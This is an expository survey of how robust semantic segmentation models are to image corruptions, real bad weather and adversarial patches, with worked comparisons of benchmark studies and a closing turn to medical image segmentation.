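Proofs and training experiments cover only a few designs each. Surveys test dozens of trained models under the same attacks or image damage and look for patterns, such as whether more accurate models are also more robust. An engineer can use a reliable pattern to choose a model without testing every candidate. The surveys find patterns for noise, blur and bad weather but almost none for strong attacks, and different models often do best on the two kinds of test.

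### Nineteen kinds of image damage

Kamann and Rother (2019) ran the first broad survey of this kind for segmentation, *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*. They applied 19 kinds of damage, including noise, blur, snow, fog, JPEG compression and lens distortion, to images from Cityscapes, Pascal VOC and ADE20K, which gave almost 400,000 test images. They trained the models only on clean images. Most experiments used DeepLabv3+ with six CNN backbones: the lightweight MobileNet-V2, two ResNets and three sizes of Xception. On Cityscapes they also tested six other models.

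They compared each model with a reference model in two ways. Corruption degradation (CD) divides the model's error (100 minus mIoU) on damaged images by the reference's error. Relative corruption degradation (rCD) divides the mIoU points the model loses when images are damaged by the points the reference loses. Lower is better for both.

In fog, the mIoU of DeepLabv3+ fell from 78.6 to 64.1 with Xception-71, the largest Xception, and from 72.0 to 47.4 with MobileNet-V2. With MobileNet-V2 as the reference, Xception-71 has a CD of 35.9/52.6, or 68%, and an rCD of 14.5/24.6, or 59%. In snow, Xception-71 scored 18.8 and MobileNet-V2 scored 13.7, so the CD is 94% but the rCD is 103%. Xception-71 still segmented the snowy images better, but it lost more points than MobileNet-V2.

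Among the DeepLabv3+ backbones, both measures mostly improved as clean accuracy rose, and Xception-71 was the most robust on all three datasets. Among the six other models, only CD improved as clean accuracy rose. The more accurate ones scored higher on damaged images, but the damage lowered their scores by slightly more points. The evidence that robustness rises with accuracy is therefore strongest within the DeepLabv3+ family, and for the other models it depends on the measure.

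These are some of the Cityscapes results, in mIoU averaged over severity levels:

| Model | Clean | Gaussian noise | JPEG | Snow | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3+ (Xception-71) | 78.6 | 14.9 | 40.2 | 18.8 | 64.1 |
| The same with a Dense Prediction Cell | 78.8 | 7.3 | 32.0 | 14.4 | 64.0 |
| PSPNet | 78.8 | 11.0 | 21.4 | 8.4 | 34.4 |
| GSCNN | 80.9 | 5.5 | 12.0 | 12.4 | 67.9 |
| FCN8s (VGG) | 66.7 | 6.7 | 21.2 | 11.3 | 37.6 |

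PSPNet and DeepLabv3+ with Xception-71 are almost equally accurate on clean images, but DeepLabv3+ scored higher under 17 of the 19 kinds of damage, with a 30-point lead in fog. An engineer choosing between these two trained models would have good reason to prefer DeepLabv3+.

PSPNet was usually the most robust model on Cityscapes in the 2018 attacks, but FCN8s beat it here in both snow and fog, even though FCN8s scored 12 points lower on clean images. The two studies may have used different weights, but the reversal is a reason not to use attack results to predict performance in bad weather. A single average over all kinds of damage can also mislead. Of the twelve models, GSCNN scored best in fog and worst under Gaussian noise and JPEG compression.

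### A design tuned for clean images

Kamann and Rother also changed one part of DeepLabv3+ at a time and retrained it, more than 100 times in all. Their results are therefore better evidence about architecture than a comparison of finished models.

The clearest result came from changing the part of the model that combines information from different scales. The standard version runs several filters side by side, each covering a different width of the image. The Dense Prediction Cell replaces it with a design found by an automated search for the highest accuracy on clean images. With Xception-71, it raised clean mIoU by 0.2 points but lowered the score under 14 of the 19 kinds of damage, and halved it under Gaussian noise. The search apparently produced a design too specialised for clean images. The replacement also weakened the model on Pascal VOC.

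The effects of other design choices depended on the dataset. Atrous convolutions, which spread a filter's weights apart to cover a wider area, helped against blur on Cityscapes but not on Pascal VOC. Global average pooling, which adds a summary of the whole image, improved robustness on Pascal VOC but made the Xception-71 model more vulnerable to noise on Cityscapes. None of the changes made much difference on ADE20K.

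The kind of blur also mattered. Kamann and Rother used optical design software to calculate the blur of realistic lenses, which lowered most models' scores by only about two points. Simple Gaussian blur lowered Xception-71's score by 18 points, so some of the standard synthetic damage may be harsher than anything a working camera produces. Blur still caused serious errors, with models overlooking distant people or confusing them with riders.

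### SemSegBench: 76 models under attack

SemSegBench, published in 2025, added attacks to the survey and included transformers. Its 76 models come from 29 combinations of architecture and backbone, most of them counted several times, once for each training dataset. The training datasets are ADE20K, Cityscapes and Pascal VOC, and a fourth dataset, ACDC, is used for tests in real bad weather.

Every model has two worst-case scores. The attack score is its lowest mIoU under PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD, each run for 20 steps. The corruption score is its lowest mIoU under 15 common corruptions, all at the third of five severity levels. With a worst-case score, good results in mild blur can't offset a failure in snow, but one corruption can determine a model's rank.

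At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, almost every model scored close to zero, and the researchers concluded that such attacks are too strong for studying correlations. Mask2Former, which predicts whole regions and their classes instead of labelling pixels one by one, seemed to be a partial exception. In the main text, the researchers cite it as evidence that design matters more than size, because it withstood attacks better than the much larger InternImage.

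The appendix undermines that example. SegPGD and CosPGD need a separate loss for each pixel, which Mask2Former doesn't provide, so it was tested only with PGD. In another test on ADE20K, with 40 steps of PGD and a budget of just 2/255, Mask2Former's mIoU fell to 0.35, while a small SegFormer kept 3.8. The researchers conclude that Mask2Former is harder to attack rather than more robust. Its earlier lead, like several in the 2018 comparison, was measured with a short attack.

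Under ℓ2 attacks the models' scores did differ, and models with better clean scores also kept more accuracy. This was probably a much weaker test than the ℓ∞ attacks. The appendix gives a budget of 64 and a step size of 0.1, although two figure captions give the budget as 8/255. Twenty steps of 0.1 can change the image by at most 2 in ℓ2 distance, so 64 probably means 64/255, or about 0.25. On a full Cityscapes image, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm about 300 times as large. The ℓ2 ranking may therefore show which models fail later as attacks get stronger, just as the rankings for perturbations of a fraction of a colour level did.

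### Correlations in the summary and in the appendix

SemSegBench's summary table reports a strong positive correlation among clean accuracy, robustness to attacks and robustness to corruptions, except for ℓ∞ attacks. Its appendix also reports a strong correlation between clean accuracy and ℓ2 robustness, but only "some correlation" between clean accuracy and robustness to corruptions. It reports no high correlation between ℓ2 robustness and robustness to corruptions, and recommends that researchers work on the two separately. The companion survey of 61 object detectors found no correlation between robustness to attacks and robustness to corruptions.

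This weakens the diagnostic argument for adversarial testing. On the appendix's evidence, an engineer who is worried about fog should test with fog.

Robustness rankings also carried over poorly between datasets. Designs with high clean scores on Cityscapes nearly always scored high on ADE20K too, but the correlation between the two datasets was weak for ℓ2 attacks and for corruptions. Under ℓ∞ attacks, the models retained too little accuracy to measure a correlation. Both datasets consist of everyday photographs, so there is even less reason to expect a ranking from street scenes to hold for medical scans.

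Parameter count mattered only moderately. Larger models tended to score better on clean images, but size predicted robustness less well, though SegFormer and InternImage with large backbones resisted ℓ2 attacks to some extent.

### Synthetic damage and real weather

Synthetic corruptions are useful to a carmaker only if they predict performance on the road. The ACDC dataset can be used to check this because it contains real driving images taken in fog, rain, snow and darkness, and has the same classes as Cityscapes. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) tested models trained on Cityscapes against both ACDC and synthetically corrupted Cityscapes images.

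They report Pearson correlations, which range from −1 to 1 and measure how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. The last column of the table converts each correlation r into the chance that two randomly chosen models come in the same order in both tests, where 50% is no better than a coin toss. The formula, 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, assumes that the scores follow a two-dimensional normal distribution.

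| Synthetic damage | Real condition | Correlation r | Chance of the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 15 kinds | All of ACDC | 0.759 | 77% |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 83% |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 74% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | 61% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | 59% |

Agnihotri and colleagues call the first correlation very strong and conclude that researchers don't need to photograph real bad weather. That conclusion is too strong for a safety decision, because synthetic fog is a poor guide to real fog. Synthetic frost, which lays a picture of ice crystals over the image, is a better guide, but this may be partly luck, since it wasn't designed to imitate fog. The weak result for night is less surprising, because the brightness corruption makes images lighter. The worst of the 15 scores correlated slightly better with ACDC than their mean did.

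The models in the test are also not independent of one another. Of the 26 combinations of architecture and backbone on the Cityscapes list, six are sizes of SegFormer and five are sizes of InternImage. If every SegFormer does well in both tests and every older ResNet model does badly in both, the correlation will be high even if a different SegFormer is best in each test. The researchers used only one severity level, so the correlations could change with milder or heavier damage.

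### Using a correlation to choose between two models

A correlation across a whole field of models is weak evidence about two that are close together. Kamann and Rother's six DeepLabv3+ backbones show why:

| Backbone | Clean mIoU | mIoU under Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2 | 72.0 | 6.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.6 | 6.5 |
| ResNet-101 | 77.1 | 13.2 |
| Xception-41 | 77.8 | 17.0 |
| Xception-65 | 78.4 | 15.0 |
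| Xception-71 | 78.6 | 14.9 |

The Pearson correlation between the two columns is 0.77, almost the same as between synthetic damage and ACDC. Six models form 15 pairs, and the more accurate model does better under noise in 12 of them and worse in three. Kendall's tau, a common measure of rank agreement, is the difference between those counts divided by the number of pairs, or (12 − 3)/15 = 0.6.

The three pairs in the wrong order are the three possible pairs of Xception backbones. These backbones have the best clean scores, so an engineer would most likely be choosing among them. The correlation comes mainly from the difference between strong and weak models, and an engineer would not have shortlisted the weak ones.

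The effect of closeness can be estimated. If two models' synthetic scores differ by d standard deviations, the chance that the leader also leads in the real test is

Φ( r·d / √(2(1 − r²)) )

under the same assumption of normally distributed scores, where Φ is the normal distribution function. With r = 0.759, a gap of two standard deviations gives 95%, a gap of one gives 80%, and a gap of 0.2 gives 57%. Synthetic tests can therefore remove clearly weak candidates from a long list. To choose between the last two, the engineer needs images of the real condition, ideally from the camera that the car will use.

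A correlation also doesn't show whether either model is good enough, because two models can keep the same order in real snow while both miss pedestrians.

### Transformers against convolutional networks

SemSegBench concludes in its summary that transformers cope better with corruptions than CNNs, but its choice of models makes it hard to tell whether the backbone or the decoder is responsible. The SegFormer backbones appear only with SegFormer's own decoder, and most of the ResNets have older decoders from the DeepLab family or PSPNet. Only Mask2Former and, on ADE20K, UPerNet appear with both kinds of backbone. InternImage, one of the strongest models under corruptions, is also a CNN, built from a flexible kind of convolution.

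*A Comprehensive Study of Vision Transformers on Dense Prediction Tasks* (Jeeveswaran, Kathiresan and colleagues, 2022) controlled more of these factors. It put the same simple decoder on three sizes of DeiT, a vision transformer, and on three CNNs of similar size. All six backbones were pre-trained on ImageNet, then trained for segmentation with the same optimiser and image alterations on COCO-Stuff, a collection of everyday scenes with 172 classes.

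Each transformer beat its CNN counterpart under all 15 common corruptions. The middle-sized transformer, DeiT-S, kept on average 76% of its clean mIoU, while ResNet-50 kept 61%. The smallest transformer, with 11 million parameters including the decoder, averaged 25.9 mIoU under corruption, slightly more than the 25.2 of a CNN with 93 million, although the CNN scored higher on clean images. The transformers also did better on road scenes from another dataset, without further training.

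The attack results were mixed, although the abstract says that transformers are more robust to attacks as well. Jeeveswaran and colleagues used PGD with the same short schedule as the 2018 comparison, which runs ten steps at ε = 8. CNNs did better under untargeted attacks on segmentation at the larger budgets. Transformers did better under a targeted attack that tried to swap the labels for people and cars, in which ResNet-50 lost 50% of its IoU for cars and DeiT-S lost 21%. Which family was more robust depended on the type of damage and the attacker's goal, and a longer attack might change the ranking again.

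The researchers suggest that self-attention helps transformers, but the CNNs they tested were older designs: ResNets and a close relative. *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* (Pinto, Torr and Dokania, 2022) tested that explanation on image classifiers, adding ConvNeXt, a CNN that borrows many design choices from transformers but has no self-attention. It found "no clear winner" when the models were pre-trained on the same large image collection, ImageNet-21k.

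Pinto and colleagues also explain why earlier comparisons favoured transformers. One study pre-trained its transformers on ImageNet-21k but trained its CNNs from scratch on the much smaller ImageNet-1k. Identical training can also be unfair, as when another study cut its transformers' training from 300 epochs to 100 and removed some image augmentations to match the CNNs, which made the transformers much worse. Pinto and colleagues therefore kept each family's usual training recipe. This suits an engineer who wants the best available model, but it doesn't isolate the effect of architecture.

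One of their experiments tested whether self-attention stops a model from relying on shortcuts. They joined a picture of a handwritten digit to a photograph, so that either half was enough to identify the class. After training, they replaced one half with a random image of the same kind. Nearly every model stayed almost 100% accurate when the photograph was replaced, but accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing, when the digit was replaced. Transformers and CNNs had both learned the easy digits and ignored the photographs, even though self-attention gives a transformer access to the whole picture.

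### Modern models in real bad weather

For segmentation, newer transformers and convolutional networks both seem more robust than ResNets. In *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, de Jorge, Volpi and colleagues (2023) tested Cityscapes-trained models on ACDC and on IDD, a set of street scenes from Hyderabad, Bangalore and their outskirts. Three kinds of transformer (SETR, Segmenter and SegFormer) and the convolutional ConvNeXt all beat the ResNet models, and their lead grew as the images became less like Cityscapes. From Cityscapes to ACDC, the error (100 minus mIoU) roughly doubled for the newer models and tripled for the ResNets.

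SETR and Segmenter were among the best models on ACDC but hardly better than a ResNet on Cityscapes, so the Cityscapes scores alone would have given an engineer no reason to choose them. No family was best on all three datasets. The models kept their original training recipes, so their pre-training may explain part of the difference, as it did for the three street-scene models that Kerssies and colleagues tested.

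The newer models were no better calibrated than the older ones. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 90% of the pixels it labels with 90% confidence are correct. Calibration error was about forty times as high on ACDC as on Cityscapes for old and new models alike. A car that slows down when its segmentation model has low confidence would therefore get a much less reliable signal in bad weather, when it needs it most. In another test, de Jorge and colleagues used the models' confidence to recognise images from unfamiliar conditions, and a small ResNet-18 did best. The most accurate model in bad weather may therefore not be the best at detecting bad weather.

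*Segment-Anything Models Achieve Zero-shot Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares the two families more closely. It tests OneFormer, a transformer-based segmentation model, with either a Swin (transformer) or a ConvNeXt (CNN) backbone. Both versions scored 83.0 on clean Cityscapes images. Under 19 kinds of synthetic damage at mild to medium severity, Swin led in eight, ConvNeXt led in seven, and they tied in four. Swin was better in snow (65.9 against 57.3) and ConvNeXt under Gaussian noise (71.0 against 67.5). At these severities, the choice between them depends on the kind of damage the engineer expects.

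### Segment Anything and other large models

The Segment Anything Model (SAM) was trained on about 11 million images and more than a billion outlined regions. It outlines objects without naming them, so it can't label a street scene on its own. Yan and colleagues combined it with a second model, SegFormer or OneFormer, that assigns a class to each pixel. Every pixel within a SAM outline then gets the class that the second model assigned most often there.

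They conclude that SAM makes segmentation robust without extra training on street scenes, but their table suggests that the robustness comes from OneFormer, the model they paired with it. OneFormer alone, with its Swin backbone, scored higher than SAM with OneFormer under all 19 kinds of damage, with 81.6 against 76.9 in fog and 65.9 against 58.3 in snow. OneFormer had been trained on Cityscapes, which gives it an advantage, but the comparison offers no evidence that adding SAM helps.

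The attacks were FGSM and ten steps of PGD. The PGD results, in mIoU, look impressive for the OneFormer versions:

| Model | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| SAM with SegFormer | 21.6 | 21.3 |
| SAM with OneFormer | 53.5 | 52.1 |
| MobileSAM with SegFormer | 19.8 | 20.6 |
| MobileSAM with OneFormer | 49.6 | 52.1 |

MobileSAM is a light version of SAM. Both MobileSAM combinations scored higher at the larger budget, which cannot reflect their true robustness. Every perturbation allowed at 8/255 is also allowed at 16/255, so a competent attack should do at least as much damage at 16/255. Scores that stay flat or rise as the budget doubles are a classic sign of gradient masking. A likely cause is the majority vote within each outline, which, like rounding, gives the attacker no useful gradient. Yan and colleagues suspect that OneFormer's way of making predictions also weakens the gradient, and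 they found that more PGD steps lowered the scores further.

A fair test would run several hundred steps, replace the vote with a smooth approximation when calculating gradients, and include perturbations transferred from OneFormer alone. Until someone does that, 53.5 is only an upper limit, probably well above the true value. The earlier comparison of eight kinds of pre-training on Pascal VOC gives little reason to expect that pre-training alone protects against strong attacks.

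Speed is another obstacle to using SAM in a car. On a desktop graphics card, SAM took 452 milliseconds per image and MobileSAM took 8. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels more than six metres in 452 milliseconds.

The more recent AD-SAM, by Patel and colleagues, adapts SAM to driving by keeping its image encoder fixed and adding a trainable ResNet-50, which supplies finer detail about street scenes. It scored 76.3 on Cityscapes and 64.7 on BDD100K, a more varied American driving dataset, and beat DeepLabV3 by 3.5 and 5.0 points under the same training protocol. The evaluation covers accuracy, the amount of training data and transfer between the two datasets.

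Patel and colleagues report that AD-SAM keeps 84.88% of its score when trained on Cityscapes and tested on BDD100K, the highest share among their models. That percentage is the ratio of its two headline scores, 64.74 on BDD100K and 76.27 on Cityscapes. If the BDD100K score came from a model trained on BDD100K, the ratio compares two separately trained models and doesn't measure how well either one performs on unfamiliar roads.

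## Printed patches and damage to part of an image

Most of the attacks so far change pixels all over the image, which requires access to the car's camera data. Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Real-World Adversarial Robustness of Real-Time Semantic Segmentation Models* that someone with that access would have more effective ways to attack the car than fooling its segmentation model. An attacker who prints a patch on a billboard or road sign doesn't need that access, because the car's camera captures the patch as part of the scene.

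A patch fills only a small part of the view, and the attacker can't adjust it to each image. The car's camera captures it from many distances and angles and in changing light. The attacker therefore looks for a pattern that works on average over many street scenes, sizes and positions, much as Arnab and colleagues averaged their attack over random JPEG compression or blur.

A segmentation model classifies a pixel using the pixels around it, so a patch printed on a billboard can change the labels elsewhere in the image. This makes the patch dangerous, because errors only on the billboard itself would do little harm.

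### From pasted patches to a printed poster

Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, tested three real-time CNNs (ICNet, BiSeNet and DDRNet) in increasingly realistic settings. They began by pasting patches onto Cityscapes images, where they also tested the slower PSPNet. These are the mIoU scores with patches of 200 by 400 pixels, or 3.8% of the image:

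| Model | Clean | Random pattern | Patch for varying positions | Patch for one fixed position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICNet | 78 | 67 | 50 | 45 |
| BiSeNet | 69 | 61 | 29 | 21 |
| DDRNet | 78 | 71 | 59 | 42 |
| PSPNet | 79 | 73 | 23 | 0 |

The random pattern is the fair baseline because it hides the same part of the street but isn't designed to mislead the model. The patch for varying positions lowered DDRNet's score by 12 points more than the random pattern did, and PSPNet's by 50 points more. PSPNet was usually the most robust model on Cityscapes in the 2018 comparison, so an engineer who followed that ranking would have picked the model most damaged by patches.

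According to the paper's supplementary material (2022), the patches ruined PSPNet's whole output but distorted the output of DDRNet and ICNet only near the patch. BiSeNet was in between.

Nesti and colleagues then moved to CARLA, a driving simulator, and put patches of 3.75 by 7.5 metres on three billboards in a virtual town. They first retrained the three real-time networks on simulated images. The table shows mIoU with a random pattern on the billboard, then with a patch designed for that particular billboard:

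| Model | Billboard 1 | Billboard 2 | Billboard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICNet | 51 → 48 | 64 → 61 | 63 → 59 |
| BiSeNet | 44 → 31 | 60 → 58 | 47 → 45 |
| DDRNet | 51 → 46 | 62 → 49 | 65 → 59 |

The average loss is about 6 points. On Cityscapes, patches designed for varying positions lowered the same three networks' scores by 8 to 18 points at the smallest size and 20 to 35 at the largest. Patches designed for one fixed position, the most damaging kind on Cityscapes, lowered scores by at most 2 points in the simulator. The comparison is loose because a distant billboard fills less of the image than a pasted patch, although this is also true on a real street.

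The networks' robustness ranking changed from one billboard to the next. BiSeNet lost the most accuracy at the first billboard and the least at the other two, while DDRNet lost the most at the second. An engineer who tested only one of the first two billboards would have rejected BiSeNet or DDRNet depending on which one they chose.

In the last test, Nesti and colleagues printed a 1 by 2 metre poster designed to fool ICNet and photographed it on a street near their laboratory. The poster changed the model's labels over a sizeable area, which a random poster did not. However, its effect did not reach distant parts of the scene, and it weakened as the poster got further from the camera. The researchers had no correct labels for these photographs, so they could not calculate a score.

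They conclude that the weak results outside Cityscapes cast doubt on the practical relevance of such attacks. The printed test only weakly supports this conclusion, because it used one network, which had resisted patches fairly well from the start, and a poster with a fourteenth of the area of the simulated billboards. The study included no photographs of a poster designed for PSPNet. Rossolini and colleagues later found that two patches do more damage than one, and a city street can have many billboards. They also confirmed that the damage often stays near the patch. Even local damage could matter, because parts of the pavement disappeared from ICNet's output when the simulated billboard was close, though whether such errors would change how a car drives is a separate question.

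### Patches made for another model

The attacker in these tests knew which network the car used. In *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, Shekhar, Devkota and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when the attacker guesses the wrong network. They made one patch for each of seven models, then tried every patch on every model. Six of the models were real-time CNNs, including three sizes of PIDNet, and the seventh was SegFormer. They placed each patch, which measured 200 by 200 pixels, at the centre of Cityscapes images they had not used to make it.

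| Model | mIoU, random pattern | mIoU, its own patch | Lowest mIoU, patch for another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIDNet-L | 90.0 | 79.1 | 89.8 |
| PIDNet-M | 86.2 | 73.2 | 86.1 |
| PIDNet-S | 86.5 | 77.9 | 86.3 |
| ICNet | 65.6 | 62.0 | 65.4 |
| BiSeNetV1 | 71.1 | 65.1 | 71.2 |
| BiSeNetV2 | 68.4 | 29.9 | 68.4 |
| SegFormer | 81.2 | 44.9 | 81.0 |

A patch made for one model worked on new images but had almost no effect on other models. Across the 42 pairs of different models, the largest loss was less than a quarter of a point, even when both models were PIDNets of different sizes.

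Shekhar and colleagues also observed that damage stayed near the patch in the CNNs, while in SegFormer it reached distant parts of the image. In one example, the label "building" spread over sky and trees far from the patch. But CNNs don't always withstand patches better than SegFormer. BiSeNetV2, a CNN, lost slightly more mIoU than SegFormer, and Nesti and colleagues ruined the whole output of PSPNet, another CNN.

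Patches transferred better between networks in other experiments. In the 2022 supplement, patches with twice the area, made for a different network, lowered mIoU by 2 to 9 points more than a random pattern did. DDRNet's mIoU was 62 with patches made for ICNet or BiSeNet, and 59 with patches made for it. *SwitchPatch* (2025) reports that patches made for one of DeepLabV3, SegFormer and SETR achieved the attacker's goal on another in 19% to 60% of attempts, most often between the two transformers, SegFormer and SETR.

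An attacker can also prepare a patch on several models at once. Aggarwal, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *OmniPatch*, prepared a patch on PIDNet-S and SegFormer together, then tested it on four other CNNs. It lowered their mIoU by 6 to 15 points compared with a random pattern. The two larger PIDNets lost the most, probably because they resemble PIDNet-S. SegFormer lost less than 7 points, whereas the patch that Shekhar and colleagues made for SegFormer alone lowered its mIoU by 36, so a patch that works on many models seems to do less harm to each. The two SegFormer results aren't strictly comparable, because Aggarwal and colleagues had to shrink SegFormer's input images. All these tests were digital. Xue and Li (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, report that patches prepared on several object detectors also work on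 others in real-world tests.

If an attacker doesn't know which model a car uses, a patch made for one guessed model will therefore probably do little, while a patch made using several models may do moderate damage. Following Kerckhoffs' principle, carmakers shouldn't rely on a secret design, since anyone can buy the car and study it. A robustness ranking that the whole industry followed could even help attackers guess which model a careful carmaker had chosen.

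### Accuracy inside and outside the damaged region

Local damage also has innocent causes, such as low sun that dazzles one part of the camera's view. Marchiori Pietrosanti, Rossolini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the spatial robustness of DNNs via natural and adversarial localized corruptions*, compared 14 models on both kinds of local damage. Instead of one score for the whole image, they calculated two:

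accuracy inside = correct pixels in the damaged region / all pixels in the damaged region

accuracy outside = correct pixels in the rest / all pixels in the rest

Suppose noise covers half of an image. A model that correctly labels 30% of the noisy pixels and 80% of the clean ones has an overall accuracy of 55%, and so does a model that scores 50% and 60%. The noise has probably lowered the second model's accuracy on the clean half too, but the overall figure doesn't show this.

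For natural damage, they divided each Cityscapes image into squares, picked about half at random and applied noise, synthetic snow or a brightness change. The table shows some of their results at medium severity. The figures seem to be averages over classes, because scores on undamaged images are near 80, while ordinary models label about 97% of Cityscapes pixels correctly.

| Model | Clean | Noise, inside | Noise, outside | Snow, inside | Snow, outside |
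|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SegFormer-B1 | 80.9 | 60.2 | 79.1 | 27.9 | 75.4 |
| SegFormer-B0 | 79.3 | 54.0 | 74.8 | 26.5 | 70.9 |
| DeepLabV3 (ResNet) | 80.6 | 40.3 | 67.6 | 29.2 | 68.4 |
| PSPNet | 81.6 | 35.3 | 70.9 | 14.6 | 63.6 |
| DDRNet-23 | 83.2 | 27.3 | 67.9 | 22.5 | 67.4 |

The two SegFormers beat all 12 CNNs both inside and outside the damaged squares when the damage was noise. With snow, they led only outside the squares, and DeepLabV3 did slightly better inside them. DDRNet-23 had the best score of the 14 models on clean images, but its accuracy on noisy pixels was less than half of SegFormer-B1's.

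The attacks reversed this order. Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues computed a perturbation for only a small square at the centre of the image. Almost any model fails inside such a square, so they measured accuracy only outside it. With a square of 100 by 100 pixels, SegFormer's accuracy fell from 73% to 25% at a budget of 16/255 and to 17% at 32/255. DeepLabV3 with a ResNet backbone was far more robust. PSPNet lost a lot of accuracy when the square grew to 200 by 200 pixels, which is consistent with its collapse under pasted patches.

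These figures come from three attacks on each image. It is hard for a single perturbation to change the label of every pixel, because a pattern that turns road into something else may have little effect on the sky. The researchers therefore aimed each later attack at the pixels that were still labeled correctly, and counted a pixel as wrong if any attack had changed its label. With larger squares at 16/255, one attack removed about 60% of the SegFormers' accuracy outside the square, and five attacks together removed about 95%.

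The 95% is the share of pixels that an attacker could make the model mislabel with at least one pattern, but no single image produces all those errors. A car that encounters one pattern faces an error rate closer to the 60%. The comparison also includes only two transformers, both small SegFormers, so it can't show by itself that the transformer design is responsible.

### Why the order reverses

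Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, included the missing control in an earlier experiment on image classifiers. They trained a ResNet-50 with the same settings as DeiT-small, a transformer of similar size and accuracy. They then divided each picture into 196 squares and replaced some of them with either naturally damaged or adversarial versions. The table gives the share of initially correctly classified pictures that each model then misclassified.

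| Damage | ResNet-50 | DeiT-small |
|---|---|---|
| 96 squares, natural | 18.2% | 7.4% |
| All 196 squares, natural | 49.8% | 38.9% |
| 1 square, adversarial | 30.6% | 61.5% |
| 4 squares, adversarial | 87.2% | 100% |

Since the training was the same, the reversal is better evidence about architecture than most comparisons of CNNs and transformers. Gu, Tresp and Qin attribute both results to self-attention. When a square contains ordinary noise, the transformer can give it little weight and rely on the intact squares. But an attacker can design a square that receives a large weight and so affects the whole image. Their attention maps show this shift towards the adversarial square. A CNN passes information mainly between neighbouring areas, so it can't bypass a damaged area as easily, but this also limits how far an adversarial square's influence spreads.

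The position of the patch matters for the same reason. An adversarial square fooled the small transformers about equally often wherever it was, but it fooled the ResNets mostly near the centre. Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues found a similar pattern in segmentation when they moved their attack to a corner. PSPNet is a CNN that pools information from the whole scene, which suggests that how much a model relies on distant parts of the image matters more than whether it is a CNN.

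The reversal means that a single robustness score depends on how much weight it gives to each kind of damage. Suppose an engineer averages two of the failure rates above, for 96 naturally damaged squares and for one adversarial square:

score = w × natural failure rate + (1 − w) × adversarial failure rate

The transformer has the better (lower) score if w is above 0.74, and the ResNet does if w is below 0.74. The value of w depends on how often the system will encounter dazzling light or a dirty lens, how likely a hostile poster is, and how much harm each would cause, so testing the models cannot determine it. A carmaker and a hospital could reasonably choose different models from the same measurements.

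### Combining models instead of choosing one

Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues tried to get both strengths by averaging the outputs of two models:

g = γ · f₁ + (1 − γ) · f₂

Here f₁ is a CNN that resists local attacks, f₂ is a SegFormer, and γ sets how much weight each gets. At γ = 0.4, the combination kept most of the CNN's robustness to attacks and made clearly fewer errors under local noise. The effect was strongest with DeepLabV3 as the CNN. Accuracy on clean images didn't fall, and at some settings the combination was more accurate than either model alone. The paper's text and formula contradict each other about which model gains weight as γ rises, so it would be safer to test several values when repeating the experiment.

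An attacker can target both members of the ensemble at once. Averaging does not prevent this, because the attacker can follow the gradient through the two networks together, as Arnab and colleagues did with the three scales of DeepLab v2. Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues attacked the combined model directly, with five attacks per image, so their result already accounts for such an attacker to some extent. *OmniPatch* also shows that one patch can lower the scores of both a CNN and a transformer. An ensemble probably makes an attack harder but not impossible.

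It also takes more computing, roughly the sum of what the two networks need, because the car has to process each image with both. A patch detector may need less. Rossolini and colleagues built one that detects unusually strong activations inside the network and runs in real time.

A mixture of experts combines networks more flexibly, using a small additional network, the gate, to weight each member for each image. *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Model-Level Mixture-of-Experts Architectures for Semantic Segmentation* combined two DeepLabv3+ networks, one trained on city streets and one on highways. The attacks covered the whole image, with a budget of about 13/255. The table gives mIoU for a single network trained on all the images, the plain average of the two experts, and the mixture that did best under FGSM and PGD.

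| Model | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 10 steps | One perturbation for all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 39.4 | 8.3 | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| Average of two experts | 34.2 | 7.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Mixture of experts | 44.3 | 13.0 | 2.8 | 1.1 |

The mixture helped mainly on clean images. Under PGD, it led by 1.8 points after only ten steps, but its output was too poor for a car to use. It also requires running both experts and the gate on every image. The two experts share an architecture, so they may share more weaknesses than a CNN and a transformer would. The mixture did worse than the single network under the last attack, which resembles a printed patch in that one pattern has to work on every scene.

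## Medical image segmentation

Unlike a car's camera images, CT and MRI scans are three-dimensional stacks of slices, so a medical segmentation model labels voxels, the 3D equivalent of pixels. An abdominal CT scan of 512 by 512 pixels with 80 to 225 slices has 21 to 59 million voxels, and the software usually cuts the scan into smaller blocks, segments each one and joins the results. The model has fewer classes than a car's, often just a tumour and everything else. The target may also be tiny, and adversarial training can make models miss small objects.

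In other ways the hospital's task is easier. Staff position the patient and choose the scanner's settings, and a clinician usually reviews the outline before anyone acts on it. Clinicians can also wait longer for a result, so the slow certificates from randomised smoothing might be acceptable when planning radiotherapy. Review works best against gross errors, since a radiologist will notice that the liver is missing but may not notice that a tumour's outline is a few millimetres too wide.

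### The Dice score

Medical researchers mostly report the Dice score instead of IoU:

Dice = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Suppose a tumour has 100 voxels and the model marks 100, of which 80 are correct. Then TP is 80, and FP and FN are each 20, so the IoU is 80/120, or 0.67, and the Dice score is 160/200, or 0.80. For any single outline, Dice = 2 IoU / (1 + IoU), so Dice is higher than IoU unless both are 0 or 1. A Dice score of 50 out of 100 corresponds to an IoU of 33, so the scores below look better than the mIoU of street-scene models with the same overlap.

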